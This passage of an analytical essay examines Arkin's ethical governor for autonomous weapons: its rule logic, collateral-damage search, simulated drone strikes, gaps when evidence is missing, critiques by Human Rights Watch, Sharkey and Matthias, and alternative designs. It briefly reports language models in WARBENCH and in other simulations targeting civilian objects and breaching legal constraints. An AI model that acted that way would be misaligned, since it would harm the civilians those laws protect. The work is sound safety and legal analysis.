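The authors print one constraint in full, a prohibition that protects cultural property.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, such as buildings devoted to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

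The general format also has a classification field, which puts the constraint under a heading such as discrimination or proportionality and helps the interpreter apply constraints in order.

The two descriptions are for human readers, and the interpreter works from the logical form. Nothing in the design checks that the descriptions match it. In this example they differ slightly, since the description forbids attacks on cultural property while the formula forbids attacks on anything near it. Even a formula that matches its description might not capture the law.

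The activity field lets planners switch on the constraints that a mission needs, but the design also uses it for operator overrides. A constraint has no effect when it is switched off, so anyone checking the weapon needs to know which constraints will be active and who can change them.

A prohibition describes a forbidden situation, so an attack can go ahead only if the prohibition's formula is false. If the software has not identified the target, TargetDiscriminated is false, which makes the whole formula false, so the rule does not prohibit firing at an unidentified object beside a cathedral. The governor still blocks that attack, but only because the algorithm checks that the target has been identified before it evaluates the prohibitions. A reviewer who read the rules without the algorithm would miss this check.

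### The algorithm

The algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and someone has accepted responsibility. A separate component, the Responsibility Advisor, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), deals with that last condition before the mission. The governor then works through four tests:

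1. It checks that the software has identified the target confidently enough. If not, the robot does not attack.
2. It checks that every active prohibition is false. If even one is true, the robot does not attack. If the target is a person who has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the refusal and replans.
3. It checks that at least one active obligation is true, meaning that the rules of engagement require an attack on this target. If none is true, the robot continues its mission without firing.
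4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep the harm to civilians and their property acceptable. If it finds them, the robot attacks in that way.

In logical notation, let D mean that the software has identified the target, F₁ to Fₘ be the prohibitions, O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, and C the success of the search. The governor permits an attack only if the following is true:

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ C

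The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Because "and" joins the prohibitions to everything else, a single prohibition blocks an attack no matter how many orders call for it. The governor permits an attack on a lawful target only if at least one order calls for it.

The formula also shows what happens when someone forgets to load a rule. If a mistake in loading the orders leaves no obligation active, the part in brackets can't be true and the weapon never fires. If a prohibition is left out when the law is loaded, the governor has one less reason to block an attack, and there is no outward sign that the protection is missing.

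The 2009 pseudocode, a sketch of the program in near-English, goes straight from the search in the last step to the attack. The 2012 version adds an explicit test of whether the search succeeded. The change probably corrects the pseudocode rather than the design, since in the 2009 text the governor already suppresses the attack when the search fails.

### How the governor weighs civilian harm

The search follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to aim at the military goal and also deliberately try to reduce harm to civilians. Regarding civilian deaths as an unintended side effect is not enough.

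The collateral damage estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It checks every position from which the robot could release that weapon successfully and discards any that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", including damage to buildings and the number of civilian, friendly and enemy casualties. It keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is still too high, it moves on to a less effective weapon and repeats the process. When no weapons are left, the governor suppresses the attack.

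Whether the harm is too high depends on the target's military necessity, a rating from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The prototype used this table:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical. They do not define how many deaths separate "low" from "medium", or how the estimator should compare a death with a damaged building. The governor also does not check the rating it is given for a target. Raising that rating from 2 to 5 would remove the table's limit on civilian harm, although the prohibitions would still apply.

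The weapon data were also hypothetical. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, the prototype gave a GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb, a 90% chance of success. It assumed the bomb would harm civilians within 2,000 feet and damage buildings within 500 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance of success, and the corresponding distances were 20 and 10 feet. A chain gun had a 2% chance and would harm civilians within one foot.

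### The funeral in the cemetery

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. A simulated fixed-wing drone flew along a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It had permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The military necessity was set to 2. The researchers programmed the control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified. This made the drone more aggressive than a real one would probably be and gave the governor attacks to block.

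In the first kill zone, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the control software proposes to attack them. The evidence generator puts four assertions on the blackboard: the software has identified the target, the target is a gathering of soldiers, it is inside a kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. The attack would comply with the rule against attacking outside the kill zones, but it would violate the cultural property rule, because both parts of that rule's formula are true. The governor suppresses the attack without considering obligations or weapons, and reports which rule it would have violated.

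Arkin and colleagues based the scenario loosely on a real event, very likely one in Afghanistan in 2006, when US forces watched a large group of Taliban fighters and considered bombing them. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the US forces decided against it after establishing that the group was in a cemetery, probably for a funeral. NBC News had reported that officers wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone but the rules of engagement prevented them.

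The governor reaches the same decision as the people did, but the people had the harder task. The US military said its forces had watched the group for a significant period before working out where it was and what it was doing, whereas the simulation gave the governor the cemetery's location. The test therefore shows that the rule works once the facts are known, but it does not measure how often a drone would recognize a cemetery.

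### The convoy near the hospital

In the second kill zone, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stopped taxi to the south. The control software again proposes an attack. This time no prohibition applies, because the convoy is a military target inside the kill zone. An obligation to engage enemy convoys does apply, so the governor moves on to the search.

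The governor begins with the GBU-12. It rejects release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because they break the rule that protects medical facilities. It also rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for the target's military necessity. Eventually it finds a position from which the bomb should destroy the convoy and leave both buildings standing. The people in the taxi may die, but the table allows low collateral damage at level 2, so the governor permits the attack.

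This does not necessarily make the result unlawful, because proportionality does not forbid every civilian death. But the pseudocode shows a weakness in the search, which returns a solution as soon as a weapon has an acceptable release position. Once the bomb had passed, the search would not have tried the missile. A Hellfire harms civilians within only 20 feet in this simulation and might have spared the taxi, but with a lower chance of success. If the drone had fired all four missiles and their results were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, compared with 90% for one bomb. A commander who has to take all feasible precautions would at least want to know about that option.

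Under the prototype's published numbers, the bomb can destroy the convoy without harming the residents of the apartment building only if the building is more than 1,000 feet from the convoy. The bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy, the assumed radius for harm to combatants, and more than 2,000 feet from the residents. Sparing the building itself is much easier because the assumed radius for structural damage is 500 feet.

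The two missions provide only limited evidence about a real weapon. The researchers say that they presented the drone with a variety of situations, but the 2009 paper describes only these two, both simulated with invented parameters. It reports no error rate or decision times for the governor. It does show that the parts work together and that the algorithm can sensibly refuse a whole attack in one case and particular release positions in another. Arkin has since called the aim "bounded morality", meaning that a system keeps to moral standards in the situations it was designed for, such as specific battlefield missions.

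### When evidence is missing

If the hospital had opened last month, was not on the drone's map and looked like an ordinary building from the air, the evidence generator would not assert that a medical facility was nearby. The interpreter appears to treat a missing assertion as false, although Arkin and colleagues do not specify this. The constraints use a logic with only two values, true and false, and every example of evidence records something the software found, rather than something it looked for and established was not there.

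If this inference is right, the governor would treat "there is no hospital" and "nobody knows whether there is a hospital" in the same way. The prohibition would be false in both cases, and the attack could proceed. The search might also increase the danger to the hospital. With apartments to the north and a taxi to the south, the estimator could move the point of impact west, towards the hospital, because it had no record of anyone there.

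Not all missing evidence is dangerous in this way. If the software fails to assert that it has identified the target, the governor refuses the attack, and it also refuses if it has no evidence that an obligation applies. For some prohibitions the result depends on the wording. A rule against attacks outside the kill zone could take either of two forms:

- NOT TargetWithinKillZone
- TargetOutsideKillZone

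The two wordings mean the same thing to a person, but they give different results if the drone loses its position and neither assertion reaches the blackboard. The version with NOT is then true and stops the attack, while the other is false and allows it. The evidence in the cemetery scenario includes an assertion that the target is within the kill zone, which suggests that the prototype used the safer wording for this rule.

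Certainty thresholds can cause the same problem. A high threshold is cautious when the software is identifying combatants. But if the same threshold applies to hospitals, and the software is only 60% sure that a building is one, which is below the threshold, it makes no assertion and the hospital loses its protection. The design allows a different threshold for each class of object, so planners could set a low one for protected buildings. The governor would then also refuse more attacks near buildings that turn out to be warehouses.

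A more thorough remedy would be to add a third value, "unknown", and permit an attack only when every prohibition is known to be false. The governor would then block the attack on the convoy until someone had established that no hospital was within range of the blast. In open desert, a recent survey might establish this for every protected building at once. In a city under bombardment, where clinics move into basements and schools, the governor might block almost every attack. An armed force may not want such a weapon, even though the blocked attacks would accurately reflect how little anyone knew.

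The simulated missions could not expose this problem because, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, they supplied the governor with suitable information from the start. Most of the other ethical reasoning systems they survey likewise have evidence provided for them or gather it in very simple ways.

The 2009 paper describes one message that tells the lethality permitter to suppress an attack and another that tells it to permit the attack, but does not cover the case in which neither arrives. If the permitter blocks an attack only when it receives a suppression message, a crash in the interpreter would let the attack through. If it waits for permission, the same crash would prevent the weapon from firing. A reviewer should insist that the permitter wait for permission and have someone test this by switching the interpreter off.

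Arkin's group added an ethical adaptor, which reacts to mistakes after they happen. It compares the damage the governor predicted with the damage that the robot or people on the ground observe. If the damage is significantly worse than predicted, the adaptor raises a number that its designers call "guilt", without suggesting that the robot feels anything. The size of the increase depends on civilian and friendly casualties and on damage beyond what the target's military necessity allowed. As the number grows, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The weapons stay off until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction and takes responsibility.

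In one simulated mission, a robotic helicopter drops a bomb after estimating that no civilians will die, and ground forces then find two dead. The adaptor could keep such a robot from repeating the error many times, but it works only after people have died, and only if someone notices the deaths. If the hospital is still missing from the map and nobody reports from the ground, the observed death toll might match the estimate even if civilians died.

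### What the design offers a verifier

Despite these gaps, an engineer can check the governor in ways that are impossible for a neural network. The interpreter works with a limited list of assertions, each true or false. With 20 assertions, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million, and a computer can try them all. The search over weapons and release positions is harder to test because it involves distances and estimates, but it also follows steps that a person wrote. The governor is separate from the targeting model, so retraining the model does not change the rules or the interpreter, although it may make the evidence they receive better or worse.

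People can sometimes find mistakes in the rules and the algorithm by reading them. For example, after the search pseudocode has gone through a weapon's release positions, it checks whether "Carnage" is too high, but that variable holds the estimate for the last position calculated, not the lowest estimate. Taken literally, the program could reject a weapon that had an acceptable position. A reader can also work out that this mistake could not make the program accept a weapon with no acceptable position, because whenever the last estimate is acceptable, the lowest must be too. The working program may not have contained this mistake, but nobody could find or rule out a comparable one in an image classifier by reading its parameters.

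The governor also gives a reason for each refusal, which Dennis and Fisher count among its strengths. When it stops the attack on the funeral, it cites the cultural property rule, and a person can check this against a map. If there is no cemetery at that location, the evidence was wrong. If there is one but the commander thinks the attack should have been lawful, the dispute is about the rule. In either case, the engineers know which part to examine.

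A permission is less informative than a refusal. The governor can report that an obligation was true and no prohibition was, but this record would look the same whether analysts had searched the area for hospitals and found none or nobody had searched. A verifier should therefore ask for the assertions behind each decision and the source and date of the map or sensor data they came from.

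## Writing the laws of war as rules a machine can apply

The governor's interpreter evaluates the formulas people load into it, so someone first has to turn the law into formulas. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin listed this conversion first among the "daunting problems" his group had not yet solved. He sounded less worried in an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, where he said the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because so much is already explicit. Both remarks are fair, because some legal rules are far harder to convert than others.

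### From a legal sentence to a formula

Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This is a prohibition with an exception. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions, has symbols for such rules. F(a) means that an action a is forbidden, O(a) that it is obligatory, and P(a) that it is permitted. A programmer could write the article like this:

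∀x ∀t [Civilian(x) ∧ ¬Participating(x, t) → F(Attack(x, t))]

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that for every person x and every time t, if x is a civilian who is not taking a direct part in hostilities at t, then attacking x at t is forbidden. The rule includes t because protection returns when the person stops taking part.

When the exception applies, this formula no longer forbids the attack, but it doesn't permit it either. The attack might still be disproportionate, for example. A programmer who treated the exception as permission and wrote "if Participating, then P(Attack)" would encode a different and much more dangerous rule.

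Arkin's prototype marks a constraint as a prohibition in a separate field, not with an F inside the formula. This is enough to veto attacks one at a time, but not to represent duties that arise after someone has broken a rule. Soldiers must not shoot a prisoner, for example, but if they do, they must give the prisoner medical care. In the simplest system of deontic logic, the duty not to shoot implies "it ought to be that, if you shoot a prisoner, then q", whatever q is. The duty to give care follows, but so does a duty to leave the prisoner to die. Logicians have built more elaborate systems to avoid this, and a robot that has to behave properly after its own mistake would need one of them.

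Civilian and Participating are harder to define. Suppose a drone's infrared camera shows a man digging beside a road at two in the morning. He may be burying a bomb or mending an irrigation pipe. A programmer could define Participating as digging within five metres of a military road at night. The formula would run, but it would test for digging rather than for participation in the legal sense.

The programmer also has to decide how the software handles uncertainty. Additional Protocol I helps by requiring attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If Participating stays false until there is positive evidence for it, the man keeps his protection. The missing hospital described earlier, by contrast, lost its protection for lack of evidence.

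### Which rules translate well

| Rule | What the software has to determine | How well the rule translates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only within the permitted area and time | Positions and the time | Well |
| Do not attack listed hospitals, dams or cultural sites | Whether the weapon's effects would reach a listed place | Well, if the list is complete |
| Do not attack people or vehicles with a protective emblem | Whether a red cross, red crescent or red crystal is visible | Fairly well, although people can misuse emblems |
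| Do not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight | What a person intends and can still do | Badly, apart from a few clear signals |
| Do not attack civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities | What a person is doing, and how it is connected to military harm | Badly |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | How the harm compares with the military advantage | Only as a limit that people have set beforehand |

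A governor can apply a rule about listed sites using arithmetic. If a bomb damages buildings within r feet and may land up to e feet from its aim point, the governor should permit an aim point only if every listed site is at least r + e feet away. With a damage radius of 500 feet and a possible error of 30 feet, the minimum distance is 530 feet.

The Israeli Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, checks whether the radar is friendly, and dives at it if not. Sharkey (2012) points out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that the Harpy cannot distinguish an anti-aircraft station's radar from one that somebody has put on top of a school. Even a simple rule against striking any location on a list of schools could let a governor stop that attack without understanding what a school is.

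Even this kind of rule has exceptions in law. A hospital can lose its protection if a party uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, normally only after the party ignores a warning. The hospital rule in Arkin's prototype omits this exception and protects civilian hospitals in all circumstances. This omission would make the governor block some lawful attacks, but would not make it permit unlawful ones. Programmers can safely simplify many prohibitions by dropping the exceptions that remove protection.

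Surrender is harder. Article 41 of the protocol protects people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided they refrain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. These conditions are easy to write with "and", "or" and "not", but no sensor measures an intention. Software might recognize raised arms and a dropped rifle, but it would have much more trouble recognizing that a tank crew has decided to surrender before the crew opens the hatch.

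Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the example of a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder on the ground may be seriously wounded, slightly wounded, faking an injury, or just knocked over by the blast. The sentry has to tell these apart before it fires again.

Lawyers have not settled what a programmer should encode for direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to support one side against the other. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines civilians who use AI for cyber operations and argues that the directness condition fails when several AI agents act autonomously. One version of the test depends on whether the civilian's act was an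 integral part of a concrete operation. According to the paper, nobody can apply this version without a measure of how much of the operation the civilian had fixed when configuring the agents. A programmer who chose a measure would be making law rather than translating it into code.

### What a number leaves out of proportionality

Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, but the two have no common unit, and the law leaves the comparison to human judgment. Human Rights Watch cites the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Armed forces use a similar standard, the reasonable military commander.

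The necessity table in Arkin's prototype replaces this judgment with a limit on harm. The governor permits an attack when h ≤ T(n), where h is the estimated harm, n is the target's rating from 1 to 5, and T(n) is the most harm the table allows at that rating. Every military factor a commander might consider has to be included in n, so two attacks with the same n and h always get the same decision.

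Suppose planners give every supply convoy a rating of 2 and define "low" harm as at most three civilian deaths. The rules then give the same answer for twenty trucks bringing ammunition to the front as for twenty trucks driving home empty, although a commander would gain far less by destroying the empty ones. Planners could add a rule for empty trucks, but they would have to anticipate the case, and the drone would have to detect that the trucks were empty.

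The military values of several attacks also don't simply add up. If a river has two bridges, destroying one achieves little while the other stands, but destroying both may stop an army. No fixed rating for a single bridge is right, because its value depends on what happens to the other. Ten attacks that each kill three civilians cause thirty deaths, but the governor never compares that total with what the ten attacks achieved together.

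Uncertainty is another problem. If the estimator works with averages, it counts a 1% chance of killing 300 children in a school as three deaths, the same as a strike that will certainly kill three people. A commander could reasonably reject the first but accept the second.

Another approach is to rank outcomes without giving them numbers. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that orders possible plans by which ethical principles they would violate. With a ranking, nobody has to decide how many deaths would be justified by destroying a bridge. But if the ranking always treats a civilian death as worse than losing any military gain, it forbids every attack that might kill a civilian. If it allows exceptions, somebody still has to specify which military gains justify civilian deaths, and how many.

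A numerical limit can still be useful if people don't mistake it for the legal test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses one from US military practice, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, which sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. US forces have used such values to decide when a strike needs approval from a more senior commander. A governor could likewise refer any attack above the limit to a person. An attack below the limit might still be disproportionate, so someone would have to set the limit for each mission, knowing the military value of the targets. At sea or in an empty desert, an armed force could set the limit at zero and lose very little.

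### Does the law need human judgment?

Human Rights Watch examined Arkin's governor and concluded that weapons fitted with it would still be unable to follow the law. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier has to judge what people intend. The organization argues that this requires having emotions like theirs. Its example is a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognize her fear and the children's game, while a robot might see two armed people and a third running towards it. Human Rights Watch also considers it very unlikely that programmers could prepare a robot for the endless variety of situations in which proportionality matters.

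Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, replies that a robot does not need all of a human's moral faculties and only has to follow the law better than soldiers do in narrow situations. He thinks this is possible partly because a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. This answers the example of the mother quite well, because a robot that can wait until she reaches the children does not need to understand her fear. The answer is weaker when the robot is guarding other people, because they bear the risk if it waits too long.

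Arkin also has evidence that human soldiers often fall short. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* he cites a US Army survey from the war in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. These figures do not show that a robot would do better. The mistreatment in the survey consisted of hitting or kicking people and damaging property unnecessarily, which a governor on a missile-carrying drone would do nothing to prevent. Arkin gives no error rates for people and machines making the same targeting decisions, which a fair comparison would need.

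The two sides are closer in practice than this exchange suggests. Arkin concedes that recognizing lawful targets and people who can no longer fight remains a very hard technical problem. He expects such robots to be suitable for wars between states, not for current counterinsurgencies, and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes a middle position in *Robots and Respect*. He thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics allow, but he still finds such targeting ethically problematic.

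Other replies to Human Rights Watch are less relevant to whether a machine can apply the law. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) stress that the United States and its allies have a substantial interest in keeping a technological edge, which is a reason to want these weapons but does not show that they can follow the rules. Human Rights Watch later responded to twelve claims by opponents of a ban in *Advancing the Debate* (2014).

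Arkin is right that Human Rights Watch has not shown that every lawful attack requires human emotions. A weapon that attacks only warships in open water is a clear counterexample. But the group's objection stands for the wars among civilians that concern it most, and Arkin largely accepts it there.

### Easy and hard proportionality

Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, separates two problems that people often confuse. The easy proportionality problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it does less damage, and the US military already has software for this. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all. If an attack near a school would kill all 200 children there, better software might reduce the deaths to fifty by choosing another bomb, but that would not establish that killing fifty children was acceptable.

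Sharkey also calls the governor a "back-end system" because it depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. It can't itself tell a wounded soldier from a baby. He adds that Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only negatively, as someone who is not a combatant, and that programmers cannot turn this into code. This is overstated. A programmer can define a civilian as anyone the software has not identified as a combatant, which is also the cautious choice, but then needs a workable definition of a combatant. Sharkey is also wrong that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype had a logic interpreter, but he is right that it had no method for working out how a legal rule applies in a new situation.

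Arkin's essay on noncombatants responds to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group Sharkey helped to found, though it does not discuss Sharkey by name. Arkin again concedes that his work is preliminary, but he replies that saying such systems cannot work does not make it true, and he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to building them.

The reply has held up well on perception. In 2012 Sharkey thought that machines might acquire limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. Fourteen years later, according to Ukrainian officials, a cheap drone was picking out propane tanks. But the reply does not address the hard proportionality problem. The prototype's search addresses the easy one, by finding a less harmful way to attack. The people who fill in the necessity table have to solve the hard one before the mission begins.

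Sharkey takes his complaint about language from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned that programmers mislead themselves by giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested using a name like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that the program understood. If an engineer renamed the assertion TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark in this way, the governor would still block attacks near cathedrals, and a tester could confirm it with a map. If the engineer renamed the carnage estimate and its upper limit, a tester would find only that one number has to stay below another, and could not tell from the program that this was supposed to be proportionality.

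Arkin accepts that these systems have no moral agency and that a human must always be responsible for their use. Sharkey's point about language is therefore more useful as a warning to reviewers than as a criticism of the design. Reviewers should judge each constraint by its formula and inputs rather than by its name.

### Who writes the rules?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) objects to the idea of an ethical governor itself. He argues that the comparison with a steam engine's governor is misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. An engine's owner wants the governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast can destroy itself, but a commander may lose a battle because an ethical governor works. Matthias concludes that the interests of the people who design and operate the robot make effective control impossible under Arkin's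 proposal.

Matthias also argues that the concept confuses the laws of war, the rules of engagement and morality. He gives an example in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), using the Kosovo rules of engagement that Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. Another makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, which Matthias reads as including airliners. He concludes that rules which contradict each other cannot serve as binding instructions.

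Arkin does not seem to have answered Matthias directly, but his design answers part of the objection. Prohibitions outweigh obligations in the governor, so if the software has identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, the first rule blocks the attack even if the second requires it. If the software has established only that an aircraft is flying over enemy territory, the second rule requires an attack and the first is not triggered. The design therefore protects the passengers only if the evidence is good enough to identify the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

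The design also keeps the laws of war and the rules of engagement in separate stores, so Arkin does not simply confuse them. Neither store contains morality in Matthias's sense, which includes conscience and dissent. Unlike a soldier, a governor cannot refuse an order that breaks no written rule. This limit is compatible with Arkin's more modest aim of keeping a weapon within the law, but the name "ethical" overstates what the component does.

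The conflict of interest is the most serious part of the objection. Arkin requires two people to approve any change to the stored laws of war, but both may belong to the same chain of command, which also sets the necessity ratings and can override constraints. Still, "impossible" is too strong, because armies have some reason to restrain themselves. Arkin notes in his case for ethical autonomy that atrocities damage troop morale and public opinion. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that independent third parties should design the moral component and that the public should be able to inspect the program. No army is likely to publish its targeting rules, so a more realistic safeguard would be a national inspector outside the armed forces, with access to the rules, the ratings and the record of overrides.

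### A governor that only protects

If the vaguer rules cause the trouble, one solution is to leave them out. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a minimal system they call MinAI. They contrast it with "maximally-just" designs, of which they consider Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype. With MinAI, a person chooses the target and orders the strike in the normal way. On its way to the target, the weapon checks for protected symbols, protected places and signs of surrender. If it detects one that nobody expected, it aborts the attack.

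The word "unexpected" does a lot of work here. If an armed force has already considered a hospital during targeting and decided that it has lost its protection, the weapon does not overrule that decision. People deal with the legal exceptions beforehand, and the machine needs only a short rule:

Abort if Detected(p) ∧ ¬Expected(p) for any protected object or behaviour p in the target area

The minimal system is easier to verify than Arkin's governor. It has fewer constraints, and engineers build them into the weapon instead of loading new ones for each mission. It has no obligations, necessity ratings or estimates of carnage. Testers can show the weapon a red crescent under various conditions and count how often it aborts, without first agreeing on when civilian harm becomes excessive. The minimal system also cannot move an explosion towards a hospital missing from its map, as Arkin's governor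 could, because it does not choose where a bomb lands.

Because the system can only stop attacks, adding it to a weapon should not create any new ones. But an aborted missile still has to come down somewhere, so an engineer would need to check that the place where it lands or destroys itself is safer than the target area.

Because the system is so simple, it does not protect most civilians. The taxi near the convoy in Arkin's simulation has no emblem, and neither does the apartment building. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing, but their list of protected things would not cover the train. The system also relies on a person having already judged whether the target is lawful and the attack proportionate. If an army fitted it to a drone that selects its own targets, the abort rule would still work, but nobody would have made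 those judgments about the particular target.

Fighters might paint red crosses on their tanks to avoid attack. Galliott and Scholz argue that this would be perfidy, which the law prohibits, and that an army could check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. The immediate result of a false emblem is a missed attack, not a civilian death, so the error is tolerable at first. If fighters did this often, though, commanders would be tempted to switch the system off.

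The reverse trick is more dangerous. Someone could add marks to a real emblem so that people still recognize it but software does not. When researchers altered stop signs this way, a classifier misidentified every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team's software, which first located the sign in the whole scene, correctly identified the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find this reassuring but accept that the question needs more research. They want to share the software and training pictures openly so that others can find weaknesses, although this would also help anyone practising how to fool it.

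They consider minimal systems morally required and more ambitious ones optional. The first claim is persuasive for a guided weapon that already carries a camera, provided the abort function works, because the benefit is clear and commanders lose little. This does not show that a minimal system is enough for an autonomous weapon.

### Reasons from outside the black box

Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), by contrast, want machines to reason about more of the law. Their paper, *Reasonable Machines*, proposes "ethico-legal governors", components based on symbolic logic that surround an opaque AI system. When the system proposes an action, the governor searches a formal version of the relevant law and ethics for reasons that would justify it. Benzmüller and Lomfeld compare this with people, who often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards. In their view, the AI system need not be transparent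 as long as the reasons meet the required legal or moral standards.

The formal part relies on LogiKEy, a framework that represents many logics inside one more expressive logic. Researchers can then encode a rule in several deontic logics and use automated reasoning to compare the results. This would help with the paradox about shooting a prisoner, because researchers could see which logic produces absurd duties and choose another. It could also reveal contradictions in a set of rules, like the one Matthias found in the Kosovo rules, before anyone loads the rules into a weapon.

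A weakness of the proposal is that a legal justification for an attack does not explain why the model chose the target. Suppose a model selects a truck because of its green paint, and the truck happens to carry rocket tubes. The governor could produce a valid legal reason for the attack, and the attack might be lawful, but the engineers would not learn that the model had relied on green paint. The model might next select a farmer's green truck. The governor should reject that target if it has independent evidence about the cargo, but it may justify both attacks if its evidence comes from the same model.

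Searching for a justification is also less cautious than checking that no prohibition applies. Terms like "military advantage" are so open that a thorough search may find an argument for almost any attack. An ethico-legal governor for a weapon should therefore be required to look for objections as well. *Reasonable Machines* is a research manifesto for AI systems in general and reports no experiments, so it does not show how well the approach would work.

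*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger legal framework called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would register every AI system, including autonomous weapons, to an identifiable legal person. Machine-readable "smart legal instruments" would govern what the system may do, and software would evaluate them each time the system acts. One kind of clause brings in the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment, whereas Arkin's design assumes that the stored laws of war will rarely change. In defence, a mission plan could itself be a smart legal instrument.

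The architecture uses separate methods for deterministic clauses, such as a limit on time or area, and for clauses that software has to interpret. This division matches the difference between a geographic boundary and proportionality quite closely, but it does not make proportionality easier to interpret. Blycha and colleagues list formal specification and empirical validation among their open questions, so the framework is a design without test results.

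### Letting a language model judge

A language model can assess the legal text and a description of the situation without using formulas. Recent tests give some idea of how reliable these assessments are.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on armed conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, and experts in military law annotated each scenario. Many scenarios contained a legal obstacle to an otherwise sensible plan, such as human shields or a military objective next to a protected site. The models had to recommend a course of action, and the compliance score was the share of legal constraints that their recommendations met.

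The best model scored 92.0%, and a small model designed for limited hardware scored 31.0%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced violations. Performance fell sharply when Li and colleagues withheld information or compressed the models to fit on smaller computers. This is a concern for drones, which have limited power and may lose contact with a data centre.

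Even the best score is low for a component that has to authorize attacks. If a model has a 92% chance of satisfying each constraint, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation over ten constraints is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Stronger models have appeared since the test and may well do better. The test also had the models plan operations, and checking someone else's plan may be easier. But the models received the facts in writing, while a weapon would have to get them from its sensors.

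*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports 90 simulations with three language models acting as military decision-makers. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The wide range suggests that a reviewer should not judge one model by tests of another.

Proportionality is difficult for everyone, but a simple program can correctly apply a rule against striking a known hospital every time, provided the hospital's location is in its data. Given the attacks on protected sites in the WARBENCH results, a language model should not replace such a program. An engineer could instead let the model add objections to those of the fixed rules but not cancel any. The fixed rules would then still apply if the model mistakenly approved an attack, though a mistaken objection would prevent a lawful one. The model might detect that a crowd looks like a funeral when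 no cemetery is on the map, but the lack of an objection would not be evidence that the attack was lawful.

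## Proving that a governor obeys its own rules

Another advantage of fixed rules over a language model's judgment is that engineers can sometimes prove that a governor always follows them. The proof covers every case within a stated description of the program and its surroundings, so it can rule out faults in cases that nobody thought to test.

### Checking every case

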